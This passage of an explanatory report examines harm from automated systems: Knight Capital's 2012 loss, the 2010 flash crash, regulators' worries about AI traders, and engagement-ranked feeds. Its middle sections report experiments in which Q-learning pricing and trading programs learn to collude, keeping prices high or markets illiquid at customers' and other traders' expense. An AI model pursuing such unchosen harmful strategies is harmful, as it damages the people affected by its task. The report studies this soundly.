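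The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing switched the old code on. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a new program for small investors' orders, to begin on August 1, 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once made SMARS run the old code. An order marked "yes" would go to the new program if the server had the new code, but would start Power Peg if the server had only the old code.

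SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

On the morning of August 1, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, and the eighth started Power Peg. By the time Knight stopped it, the old code had processed 212 customer orders and traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It averaged nearly 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares per order, at about 1,500 trades a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

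Knight unintentionally ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74, which means it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 percent. A firm that buys this fast tends to push up the price it pays, then has to sell for less once its buying stops. Knight's final loss was about 7 percent of the value of its positions.

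### The warnings and the failed repair

The first warnings came before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., some customers' orders for early trading caused one of Knight's systems to send emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled." The system had sent 97 of them to a group of employees by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that a procedure for dealing with them could have prevented the episode.

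Once the market opened, senior employees at Knight could see that something was wrong, because large positions were building up in an account for trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, and Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to more than three thousand times that amount. But Knight had never connected the limit to anything that could stop SMARS from trading. Its monitoring tool showed positions but not the limits, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so the staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

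Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so SMARS went on trading while technicians looked for the problem. They reasonably suspected the new code, since the trouble had started on its first day, and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. But Power Peg was still on those servers, and with the new code gone, marked orders started Power Peg there too.

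The SEC doesn't say when this repair took place or how much of the loss came after it. Brittle Stack's *One missed server and a $460 million trading loss* reconstructs the morning and includes a simulator in which users can choose when to remove the new code and see what happens.

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after real trading had resumed. It fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. After the much larger loss in 2012, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first charges that the SEC (2013) had brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

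This is strong evidence against the unintended-harm version of the grounding requirement, since everyone at Knight who knew about the trades wanted them to stop. It is weaker evidence of harm to society. Knight's money mostly went to other traders, who bought from it cheaply or sold to it at high prices, whereas nobody gained the data that NotPetya wiped. The SEC notes that some market participants got worse prices because of Knight and others got better ones.

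The case is also weak evidence against the pursuit version. SMARS kept trading while people tried to stop it, but it did nothing to prevent them. It continued because its stopping rule no longer worked, and it would have done the same if nobody had intervened.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The official explanation of the flash crash comes from a September 2010 report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report at length and adds an analysis of who traded with whom.

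The crash began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An E-mini is worth $50 times the index, which came to about $55,000 that day. Investors who own shares can protect themselves by selling E-minis, because the sale makes money if the index falls.

To get this kind of protection, a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, it started a program to sell them automatically. Prices were already unusually unstable, and offers to buy were becoming scarce. The program's instructions were to sell at 9 percent of the whole market's trading volume over the previous minute. They included nothing about price or how long the sale should take.

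A rule based on trading volume makes sense in ordinary conditions, because when many people are trading, a large seller can usually find buyers without pushing the price down much. Traders call such a market liquid, and the program used volume as a rough sign of liquidity. The blog post *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010) reprints the official report's lessons, including a warning that volume is an unreliable sign of liquidity in volatile markets.

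Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and try not to hold much at any one time. According to the official report, excerpted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), they built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 to reduce their risk. The mutual fund's program was still selling, so the market had to absorb both sets of sales.

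The high-frequency traders also began to sell the same contracts back and forth to one another, which the official report compared to a game of hot potato. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's total, but together they ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Each of these trades still counted as volume, and the selling program based its speed on volume.

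### How the seller fed on its own sales

Suppose, as a simplified example of this feedback, that other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does. Each minute the program sells 9 percent of the previous minute's total, so its first sale is 900 contracts.

If the buyers keep what they buy, the 900 contracts add only 900 to the volume. The total becomes 10,900, and the program sells 981 in the next minute. If fast traders trade the contracts among themselves so that each changes hands ten times within the minute, the 900 contracts add 9,000 to the volume. The total becomes 19,000, and the program sells 1,710.

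| Minute | Program sells, buyers keep the contracts | Total volume | Program sells, each contract trades ten times | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,710 | 27,100 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 2,439 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,095 | 40,951 |
| 5 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,686 | 46,856 |

The program soon settles at selling just under 1,000 contracts a minute if buyers keep them. When buyers trade them among themselves instead, the program is selling nearly four times as fast by the fifth minute, although nobody new has come to the market wanting to own E-minis.

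In general, let *B* be the volume that other traders produce by themselves, *r* the number of times each of the program's contracts changes hands in a minute, and *V*ₜ the total volume in minute *t*. Then

*V*ₜ = *B* + 0.09*r* × *V*ₜ₋₁.

If 0.09*r* is less than 1, the volume levels off at *B*/(1 − 0.09*r*). With *r* = 1 this is about 1.1 times *B*, and with *r* = 10 it is ten times *B*. If *r* is greater than about 11.1, the volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. So a program that is almost harmless when buyers hold on to what they buy can run out of control when they resell it.

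The example leaves out prices. It also assumes that the program's own sales cause the extra trading, but on May 6 much of that trading might have happened anyway.

### The five-second pause

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, testified that the contract's price then fell by 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. It also testified that the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, normally a quarter of a point, briefly widened to 6.5 points.

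This set off the exchange's safeguard against chains of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. When there are few buyers, one sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The safeguard halts trading if such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six points.

The exchange stopped trading for five seconds. During that time people and programs could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade. The exchange then held a short auction to find a new starting price, and trading resumed at about 1,056.50. The E-mini rose by more than 40 points, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

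According to the official report, the selling program kept running until about 2:51 and sold its remaining contracts while prices were rising. Prices had crashed before the pause and rallied after it while the program followed the same instructions, so its sales can't have been the only thing that determined the price.

The pause applied only to futures, and many individual stocks kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. According to the official report, as quoted by TraderPlanet, many of these trades were at a penny or less, or as high as $100,000. Many came from ordinary investors who had placed stop orders, which are instructions to a broker to sell once the price has fallen, and their shares sold for almost nothing. Exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades, which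 limited the damage.

### Other explanations of the crash

Many people at the time suspected that high-frequency traders had changed their behavior or caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested part of this idea with records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding little, and called the 16 busiest "High Frequency Traders" and the slower ones "Market Makers."

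They then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. The relationship was the same during the crash as on the three days before for the High Frequency Traders, but it changed for the Market Makers. So the fastest programs seem to have behaved as usual when prices fell. They normally got rid of contracts quickly, and in a falling market this added to the selling.

These firms were also far too small to absorb the sale. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts during the four days, and the mutual fund wanted to sell 75,000. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Most of these extra contracts went to traders who, Kirilenko and colleagues think, could buy E-minis because they were selling the matching shares at the same time.

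The paper agrees closely with the official report, but the two are not independent. The report drew on an early version of the paper, and all four of the paper's authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, puts more weight on the spread of trading across many separate markets. Shares in a fund called SPY follow the same index as E-minis, so their prices normally move together. If E-minis become cheaper relative to SPY, traders buy them and sell SPY, which brings in buyers from the much larger stock market. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link may have broken down during the crash. If so, the E-mini market had to absorb alone a sale that the markets together might have handled. Kirilenko and colleagues also cite work by Ananth Madhavan, who found that the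 funds with the most extreme prices had unusually fragmented trading.

Another dispute is over how aggressively the program sold. A seller can accept whatever price buyers are offering, which tends to drive the price down, or name a price and wait. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program only named prices and waited. If so, the official account would be much less convincing. But Menkveld and Yueshen found from the program's trades that about half of its orders were market orders, which take the best price available, and the other half were limit orders, which set a minimum price.

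A third account starts earlier in the day. David Easley and colleagues found that their measure of "order-flow toxicity" had been abnormally high for hours before the crash. Order flow is toxic when firms that stand ready to trade with anyone often face customers who know more than they do. The firms lose money on these customers and so have a reason to withdraw. This would help explain why buyers were already scarce when the mutual fund started selling.

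Some of the scarcity may have come from fraud. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London, with spoofing. A spoofer places large orders and cancels them before anyone can accept, so that other traders see false pressure to buy or sell. Sarao had used an automated program to do this on the day of the crash, and the authorities said he had contributed to it. He pleaded guilty in 2016. However, according to the CFTC, he had switched the program off about five minutes before prices reached their lowest point, so his orders could not have directly caused the final plunge.

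Kirilenko and colleagues used data that contain only completed trades. Spoofing works through orders that never become trades, so the data can't show how much the spoofing mattered.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The mutual fund's sale was large, the market was thin, and the links between markets may have failed under the strain. There is good evidence that the sale was a trigger, but the evidence that it would have caused a crash on a calmer day is weak, and the market's recovery while the program was still selling counts against that claim. Sarao's spoofing makes the crash a less clear example of unintended harm, though he was trying to profit from small price movements and nothing suggests that he wanted the market to collapse.

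### Automatic selling in 2025

The closest recent parallel happened in cryptocurrency markets on October 10, 2025, when President Trump threatened a new 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and prices fell sharply. Many traders had borrowed to make larger bets, leaving assets with an exchange as security. When the security no longer covers a possible loss, the exchange's software automatically closes the bet, usually by selling. These sales lower the price further, which can leave other traders short of security and lead to more sales. According to the data firm CoinGlass, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of bets this way within a day, affecting about 1.6 million traders.

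The cascade resembled the flash crash in another way. USDe, a token whose issuer aims to keep its price at one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued its customers' collateral using prices on its own market, so some customers lost their positions because of this local drop.

The evidence is less complete than for 2010 or 2012, since most of the figures come from exchanges and companies that collect their data. The $19 billion is the size of the bets, not the amount that people lost. The exchanges' software worked as intended. It is designed to close risky bets before they lose more than the customer can pay. The traders had chosen to borrow, and the tariff threat would have lowered prices even without the software. The automatic sales made the fall faster and deeper, but nobody knows by how much.

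The trading firm Jane Street lost $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month since 2016, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026). The loss was much larger than those in these cases, but it doesn't belong with them because nothing in the report suggests that a program ran out of control. Trading firms can lose enormous sums on bad bets even when their programs work perfectly.

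### What officials expect from AI traders

The European Central Bank cites an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning already accounts for 60 to 70 percent of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Regulators now worry about programs that make more of the decisions themselves.

Tobias Adrian led the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) work on monitoring the financial sector. In an essay republished as *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*, he wrote that programming mistakes may cause fewer flash crashes in the future, and that a bigger cause may be large numbers of AI systems responding to the same news at once. By this description, Knight's loss was the older kind of accident, and the flash crash was partly an early example of the newer kind, because programs were responding to one another. Adrian also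 reported IMF analysis showing that some AI-based funds change their holdings much faster than traditional ones. But he called AI's effect on markets so far "evolutionary rather than disruptive" and said that it is largely positive in normal conditions.

In a speech on June 30, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian added a concern that fast automated trading might spread to markets where a pause may not be available when people need it. Exchanges for shares and futures have automatic pauses like the one that stopped the E-mini's fall, but many bonds and private assets trade directly between firms, with no central exchange that could halt everyone at once. He also mentioned that trading programs might come to collude.

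Bank of England officials have given similar warnings. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said in June that AI trading agents could make prices more unstable if they react in unison, and that this may call for new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November her colleague Jonathan Hall warned that such agents could also threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Both were forecasting the effects of systems that are still developing, not describing a crash that AI agents had already caused.

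In October 2026 the IMF named a fall in AI companies' share prices as a top risk, as Stan (2026) reported in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*. This risk is separate from the danger of trading programs, because it comes from what investors own and would exist even if people made every trade by hand.

How likely AI traders are to react in unison may depend on how they work. In May 2026 the ECB published a comparison of two kinds of program with the same goals in the same environment. One kind used Q-learning, which means they learned by trial and error which actions brought the best results. These programs coordinated closely but were prone to extreme rushes to exit, like customers in a bank run. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were less prone to such runs, but they behaved differently from one another and were hard to predict. This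 suggests that replacing simpler learning programs with language models could reduce the danger Adrian describes, but would also make markets harder to predict.

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier sees that unpredictability as the greater problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual conference at Jackson Hole, he argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand the agents. In his conference slides, he treats past flash crashes as a warning and predicts that AI traders will make markets react even more erratically. Knight's technicians could read their program's code and needed less than an hour to stop it, but Brunnermeier doubts that people could always work out what a future trading agent was doing. He therefore recommends keeping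 some markets separate as a human fallback.

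## Can a learning program find a harmful strategy that nobody wrote?

Knight's trading program and the worms did only what their code specified, even when the results surprised the people who wrote it. A learning program's code specifies how the program learns, but not what it will learn to do, so the program might find a harmful strategy that nobody wrote into the code.

Economists have used simulated markets to test whether pricing programs can learn to collude, keeping prices high at customers' expense instead of competing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave each of two simulated sellers a program that started with no information about the market. The programs could not send each other messages and had no instructions to collude, but they consistently learned to charge well above the competitive price.

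### How a Q-learning program learns

The programs used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that the ECB also tested. A Q-learning program keeps a table of numbers, with a row for each state (a situation it can be in) and a column for each action. Each number estimates how much reward the program will collect from then on if it takes that action in that state.

In the pricing experiment, each seller could charge any of 15 prices, and the state was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous round. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 numbers. In each round a program usually picks the action with the highest number in its current row. Sometimes it picks at random, which gives it evidence about actions that look bad. It then collects its profit and changes a single number in the table:

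*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward and *s*′ the next state. max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest number in the row for *s*′. The learning rate *α* sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new evidence, and *γ* sets how much a reward next round counts compared with one now. Calvano and colleagues mostly used *α* = 0.15 and *γ* = 0.95.

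Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 in the last round. In that row, one program's table has 6.20 under the price 1.62 and 6.17 under 1.78, so the program cuts its price to 1.62. According to the experiment's demand formula, this earns it about 0.35, compared with 0.32 if it had stayed at 1.78. (The table entries in this example are invented.) But the highest number in the next row is only 5.80, because low prices have usually followed that state. The update is

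0.85 × 6.20 + 0.15 × (0.35 + 0.95 × 5.80) ≈ 6.15.

The cut raised the program's profit in that round, but the number for cutting the price is now below 6.17, so the next time both sellers have charged 1.78, the program will keep its price there.

Nothing in the table represents a rival, a price or an agreement. The program doesn't treat 1.62 as closer to 1.66 than to 1.97, and it would learn just as well if someone scrambled the row and column labels. But people made the important choices of which facts would define the rows and that the reward would be profit.

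### How far prices rose

In the simulated market, each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.473, the level at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its price. A monopolist who owned both sellers would charge about 1.925.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. The programs began by choosing at random, and the chance of a random choice after *t* rounds was e^(−*βt*). In the most closely studied setting, *β* was 4 × 10⁻⁶, so a program still chose at random two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds but 2 percent after a million. A session normally ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

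They measured the result by the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers gained:

Δ = (*π* − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ),

where *π* is the average profit per seller, *π*ᴺ the competitive profit and *π*ᴹ the monopoly profit. Δ averaged between 70 and 90 percent across the learning settings, and 85 percent at the main one. With three sellers it fell to 64 percent, and with four to 56 percent.

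*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) replicated the rise in prices. It reports an average price of 1.775 across 1,024 pairs of programs trained in the same market, which is about 20 percent above the competitive price and two-thirds of the way from there to the monopoly price. This fits the earlier profit figure, because under the demand formula two sellers who both charge 1.775 earn about 86 percent of the possible extra profit.

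### How the programs responded to a price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices stayed high only because the programs had not learned that undercutting pays. After learning had finished, they forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in response, typically to about 1.54 if both had been charging 1.78. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost more in later rounds than it gained at first.

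Economists call this a reward-punishment scheme, and many count high prices as collusion only if such a scheme supports them. Calvano and colleagues also found that prices were close to competitive when punishment could not work. Most of the extra profit disappeared if the programs had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to future profit.

John Asker and colleagues challenged this interpretation. They changed the learning rule so that a program also estimated what it would have earned at the prices it had not chosen. For programs that counted only the current round's profit, prices then fell to the competitive level. This suggested that prices had been high because the programs had not made those estimates. In a reply, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and colleagues maintained that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

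Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same response to a forced price cut, but they doubt that it is punishment. When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other still usually cut its own. A punishment rule could respond to any departure from the usual prices, so this result alone does not rule out punishment.

Their other tests are harder to dismiss. Once learning is off, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same final price or cycle of prices, so prices in those pairs would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing, but they took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

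Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable plan against each partner's finished table. A single-round price cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs, as in the original experiment. But the best plan, which could keep exploiting the partner's fixed reactions, would have raised long-run profit by 17.5 percent on average. In five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original, the figure was still 10.4 percent. So prices stayed high at least partly because neither program had tried the most profitable plan.

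I find this persuasive evidence that the programs had not learned a full strategy of deterrence. But customers pay the high price whether it results from a threat or from incomplete learning, and in both cases nobody wrote the strategy.

### Whether the result depends on time and settings

At one typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to finish learning, which would take about eight years if sellers changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices begin to rise much earlier, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first.

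But such training may not carry over to a new rival. When Calvano and colleagues matched each trained program with a new partner, the extra profit fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. The programs kept learning, and the extra profit recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched programs with learning turned off, the price rise shrank by 80 percent.

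Other learning methods may shorten the time a program needs to learn to collude. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which a neural network replaced the table. The network seemed to learn to collude more quickly, though it ended with lower profits.

Whether the programs collude also depends on the settings. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning programs that keep exploring enough do not collude. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso allowed 100 prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, the average price rose only 24 percent of the way to the monopoly level. By the demand formula, that is about 37 percent of the possible extra profit, whereas Calvano and colleagues had reported 70 percent with 100 prices. The gap may come from training, because Calvano and colleagues ran their sessions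 until the strategies settled.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) provides some mathematical support for the simulations. It proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning sellers that stop experimenting can lock in prices above the competitive level, and it gives a minimum probability that this will happen. High prices are still far from certain for learning programs in general.

### Two routes to collusion in trading

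Trading programs have more chances to learn because a round of trading can be very short. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which Q-learning programs know an asset's true value before other traders do.

Such traders can each make more by holding back. As a simplified example, suppose two of them know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and each share they buy raises the price by $1. If each buys four shares, the price rises by $8, and each trader makes 4 × $4 = $16. If each buys only three, the price rises by $6, and each makes 3 × $6 = $18. But each is tempted to buy four, because a trader who does so while the other buys three makes $20 and leaves the other with $15.

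The programs had no access to each other's trades. Each one used only the last price and the asset's previous and current true values. Even so, they learned to restrain their trading in two ways, across a wide range of conditions.

When others traded little at random and many investors did not react to news, the price showed whether someone had traded heavily. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one, so a program that bought too much set off heavy trading that lowered everyone's profits. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence." They identified it partly by forcing a program to deviate and watching the response, so the doubts about punishment in the pricing experiments may apply here too.

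When random trading was heavy, a bias in how the programs learned made them trade cautiously. A large trade sometimes loses a lot of money through bad luck. The update rule then lowers the table's estimate for that trade, and the program stops choosing it, so the estimate stays too low. If a large trade makes a lot of money through good luck, the program chooses it again, and later results correct the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a longer-lasting effect than good luck, especially on the estimates for large trades, which are the most exposed to luck. Dou and colleagues call this bias "artificial stupidity," and both programs profit from the caution it produces.

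Either way, prices reflected the asset's true value less accurately and the market became less liquid. The sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per millisecond, that would be from under six hours to about nineteen months of nonstop trading.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper itself says there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is fair as a point about ordinary usage, but like Searle's view that Deep Blue did not literally play chess, it concerns what to call the behavior. Other traders would face the worse market whatever the behavior was called.

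In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) told a European Central Bank forum that regulators look for evidence of communication or intent, which trading programs that learn would not leave. He also described newer experiments in which programs that can plan ahead learned to push a price beyond the asset's true value and then sell to traders who were following the trend.

Goldstein argued that such experiments should carry over well to real markets, because the programs have no information about whether they are in a laboratory. This avoids one problem with experiments on people, who may act differently when someone is watching. But a real market may have different rivals, rules and software, and the rematching experiments suggest that such differences can matter a great deal.

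### Evidence from German gas stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to gas stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in four measures, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to competitors (described in Clark and Ershov, 2023). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

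Stations that choose new software may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. They estimated that adoption raised profit margins by about 15 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none had. An earlier version of the study gave smaller figures, 9 percent overall and 28 percent in markets with two stations, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

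This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had merely predicted demand better, a station with no competitors should have benefited too. Where all stations adopted the software, they became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

It is less clear that the software learned this strategy for itself. Its makers disclose little about how it works. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems, so a shared supplier might explain some of the effect. A simpler explanation is that a person may have written the pricing rule without planning to collude. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, a study of online retailers, shows that simple rules for responding to rivals' prices can raise prices even when the sellers are competing. Clark and Ershov say they know of no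 direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by the software companies or gasoline brands.

The German study is therefore good evidence of harm to real customers, but weak evidence that a program found the strategy on its own. The simulations are good evidence that a program can do so, because researchers could inspect every number in the table, but no customer lost any money in them.

The simulations still make the unintended-harm version harder to defend than Knight's loss did. After Knight, a defender could say that software without understanding is safe once people have fixed the bugs. But the pricing programs worked as designed and raised profits in a way that nobody had chosen for them. A firm that asks its software for higher profits might welcome high prices, so whether the harm is unintended depends partly on what the firm expects the software to do.

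The rematched programs are also evidence about the pursuit version. When paired with a partner whose behavior was new to them, they changed their strategies and regained much of their lost profit. But researchers had already defined the market's 15 prices, its 225 states and the reward, which makes it what Jaeger calls a small world.

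## What do engagement-ranked feeds optimize, and what harm have they been shown to cause?

Engagement-ranked feeds, like the pricing programs, rely on learning, and companies run them on billions of people.

Of the cases in this report, feeds are the one where harm is most contested. Experiments show fairly clearly that a feed can expose people to angrier and more hostile posts than they would otherwise see. Researchers disagree much more about whether this changes people's opinions. The gravest accusation is that Facebook's feed contributed to mass killing in Myanmar, but nobody has separated the effect of the ranking from the effect of the people who wrote the posts.

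### How a feed ranks posts

In March 2023 Twitter, which became X that July, published part of the code behind its feed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained how it worked in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. Models trained on users' past behavior estimate how likely a particular user is to like a particular post, reply to it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds the results:

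score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. The models learn the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights and often change them.

Facebook's best-known weights date from January 2018, when it rebuilt its News Feed to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions." In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported these weights from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a significant comment or a reply to an event invitation 30. (KEYT, a television station, gives 15 for the event reply.) Facebook used these points to measure how much interaction a post sparked, and arranged the feed to maximize it.

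Suppose a feed that ranks by these points has to order two posts for one user, a friend's vacation photo and an angry post about a local election. The probabilities here are invented.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji reaction | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 5 | Score if a comment is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacation photo | 30% | 4% | 1% | 0.55 | 0.80 |
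| Angry post | 6% | 5% | 4% | 0.51 | 1.51 |

If a comment is worth 5 points, the photo ranks first, but the angry post overtakes it once a comment is worth more than about 6.3 points. At Facebook's 30 points, the angry post scores almost twice as much as the photo, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. The angry post ranks first because people argue underneath it and the formula, which doesn't measure anger, counts an argument as interaction.

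X's current system has the same form. According to X, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, predicts the reactions, and the final score is a weighted combination of those predictions. In an earlier version, Social Media Today reports, a reply had a weight of 13.5, and a reply that the post's author engaged with had a weight of 75. In August 2026 X published the weights it was using. Copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as a like, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

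Some weights are negative. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of a more recent release, lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". At those values, a 1 percent chance that the user will reject a post cancels out a 79 percent chance of a like. The formula therefore counts displeasure only when users are likely to express it by pressing a button. Someone who reads an upsetting thread to the end and replies to it still adds to its score.

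Published code can't show what a feed does to people. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported this complaint about an earlier release that year. The main reason, as Narayanan explained in 2023, is that Twitter could not release its trained models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy, so outsiders could not run the system to see which kinds of post it favored. To find that out, researchers have to compare what real users see under different rankings.

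### What the formula leaves out

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Stuart Russell (2014) warned that an optimizer will often push the variables its objective ignores to extreme values. He compared the problem to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." The warning applies directly to these formulas, because a score based only on predicted reactions ignores how truthful, hostile and varied a person's reading is.

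*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that Russell's claim is not obviously true. The claim is likely to hold when optimization pushes the variables in the objective to values that rarely occur naturally. If those variables only need to take ordinary values, the variables left out of the objective may stay ordinary too.

A feed does look for unusual values, because it picks the highest scores from a large pool. How far hostility moves then depends on how closely it is related to the score. Suppose that the scores and the hostility of the available posts both follow bell curves, with a correlation of *ρ* between them. The posts that the feed picks will then differ from the average post by

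change in hostility = *ρ* × change in score.

Both changes are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far values typically fall from their average. Picking the top 1 percent of posts raises the average score by about 2.67 SD. If the correlation between hostility and the score is a weak 0.1, average hostility rises by 0.27 SD, which users might notice but would hardly call extreme. If the correlation is 0.9, it rises by 2.4 SD, and the average post in the feed is more hostile than 99 percent of the pool. Russell's argument is therefore strongest when the ignored quality is strongly correlated with what the formula rewards.

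This calculation assumes that the pool of posts stays the same, but writers can see what succeeds and write more of it. When they do, the feed picks the most provocative posts from a pool that is becoming more provocative too. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing far better than ones about animals or self-care. One of BuzzFeed's posts about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing it or arguing about race. A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 percent to 80 percent.

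These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and political parties may have wanted an excuse for running negative campaigns. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. But Facebook's own data scientists also warned that the change was having "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 outside report that found "angry" reactions dominated many pages.

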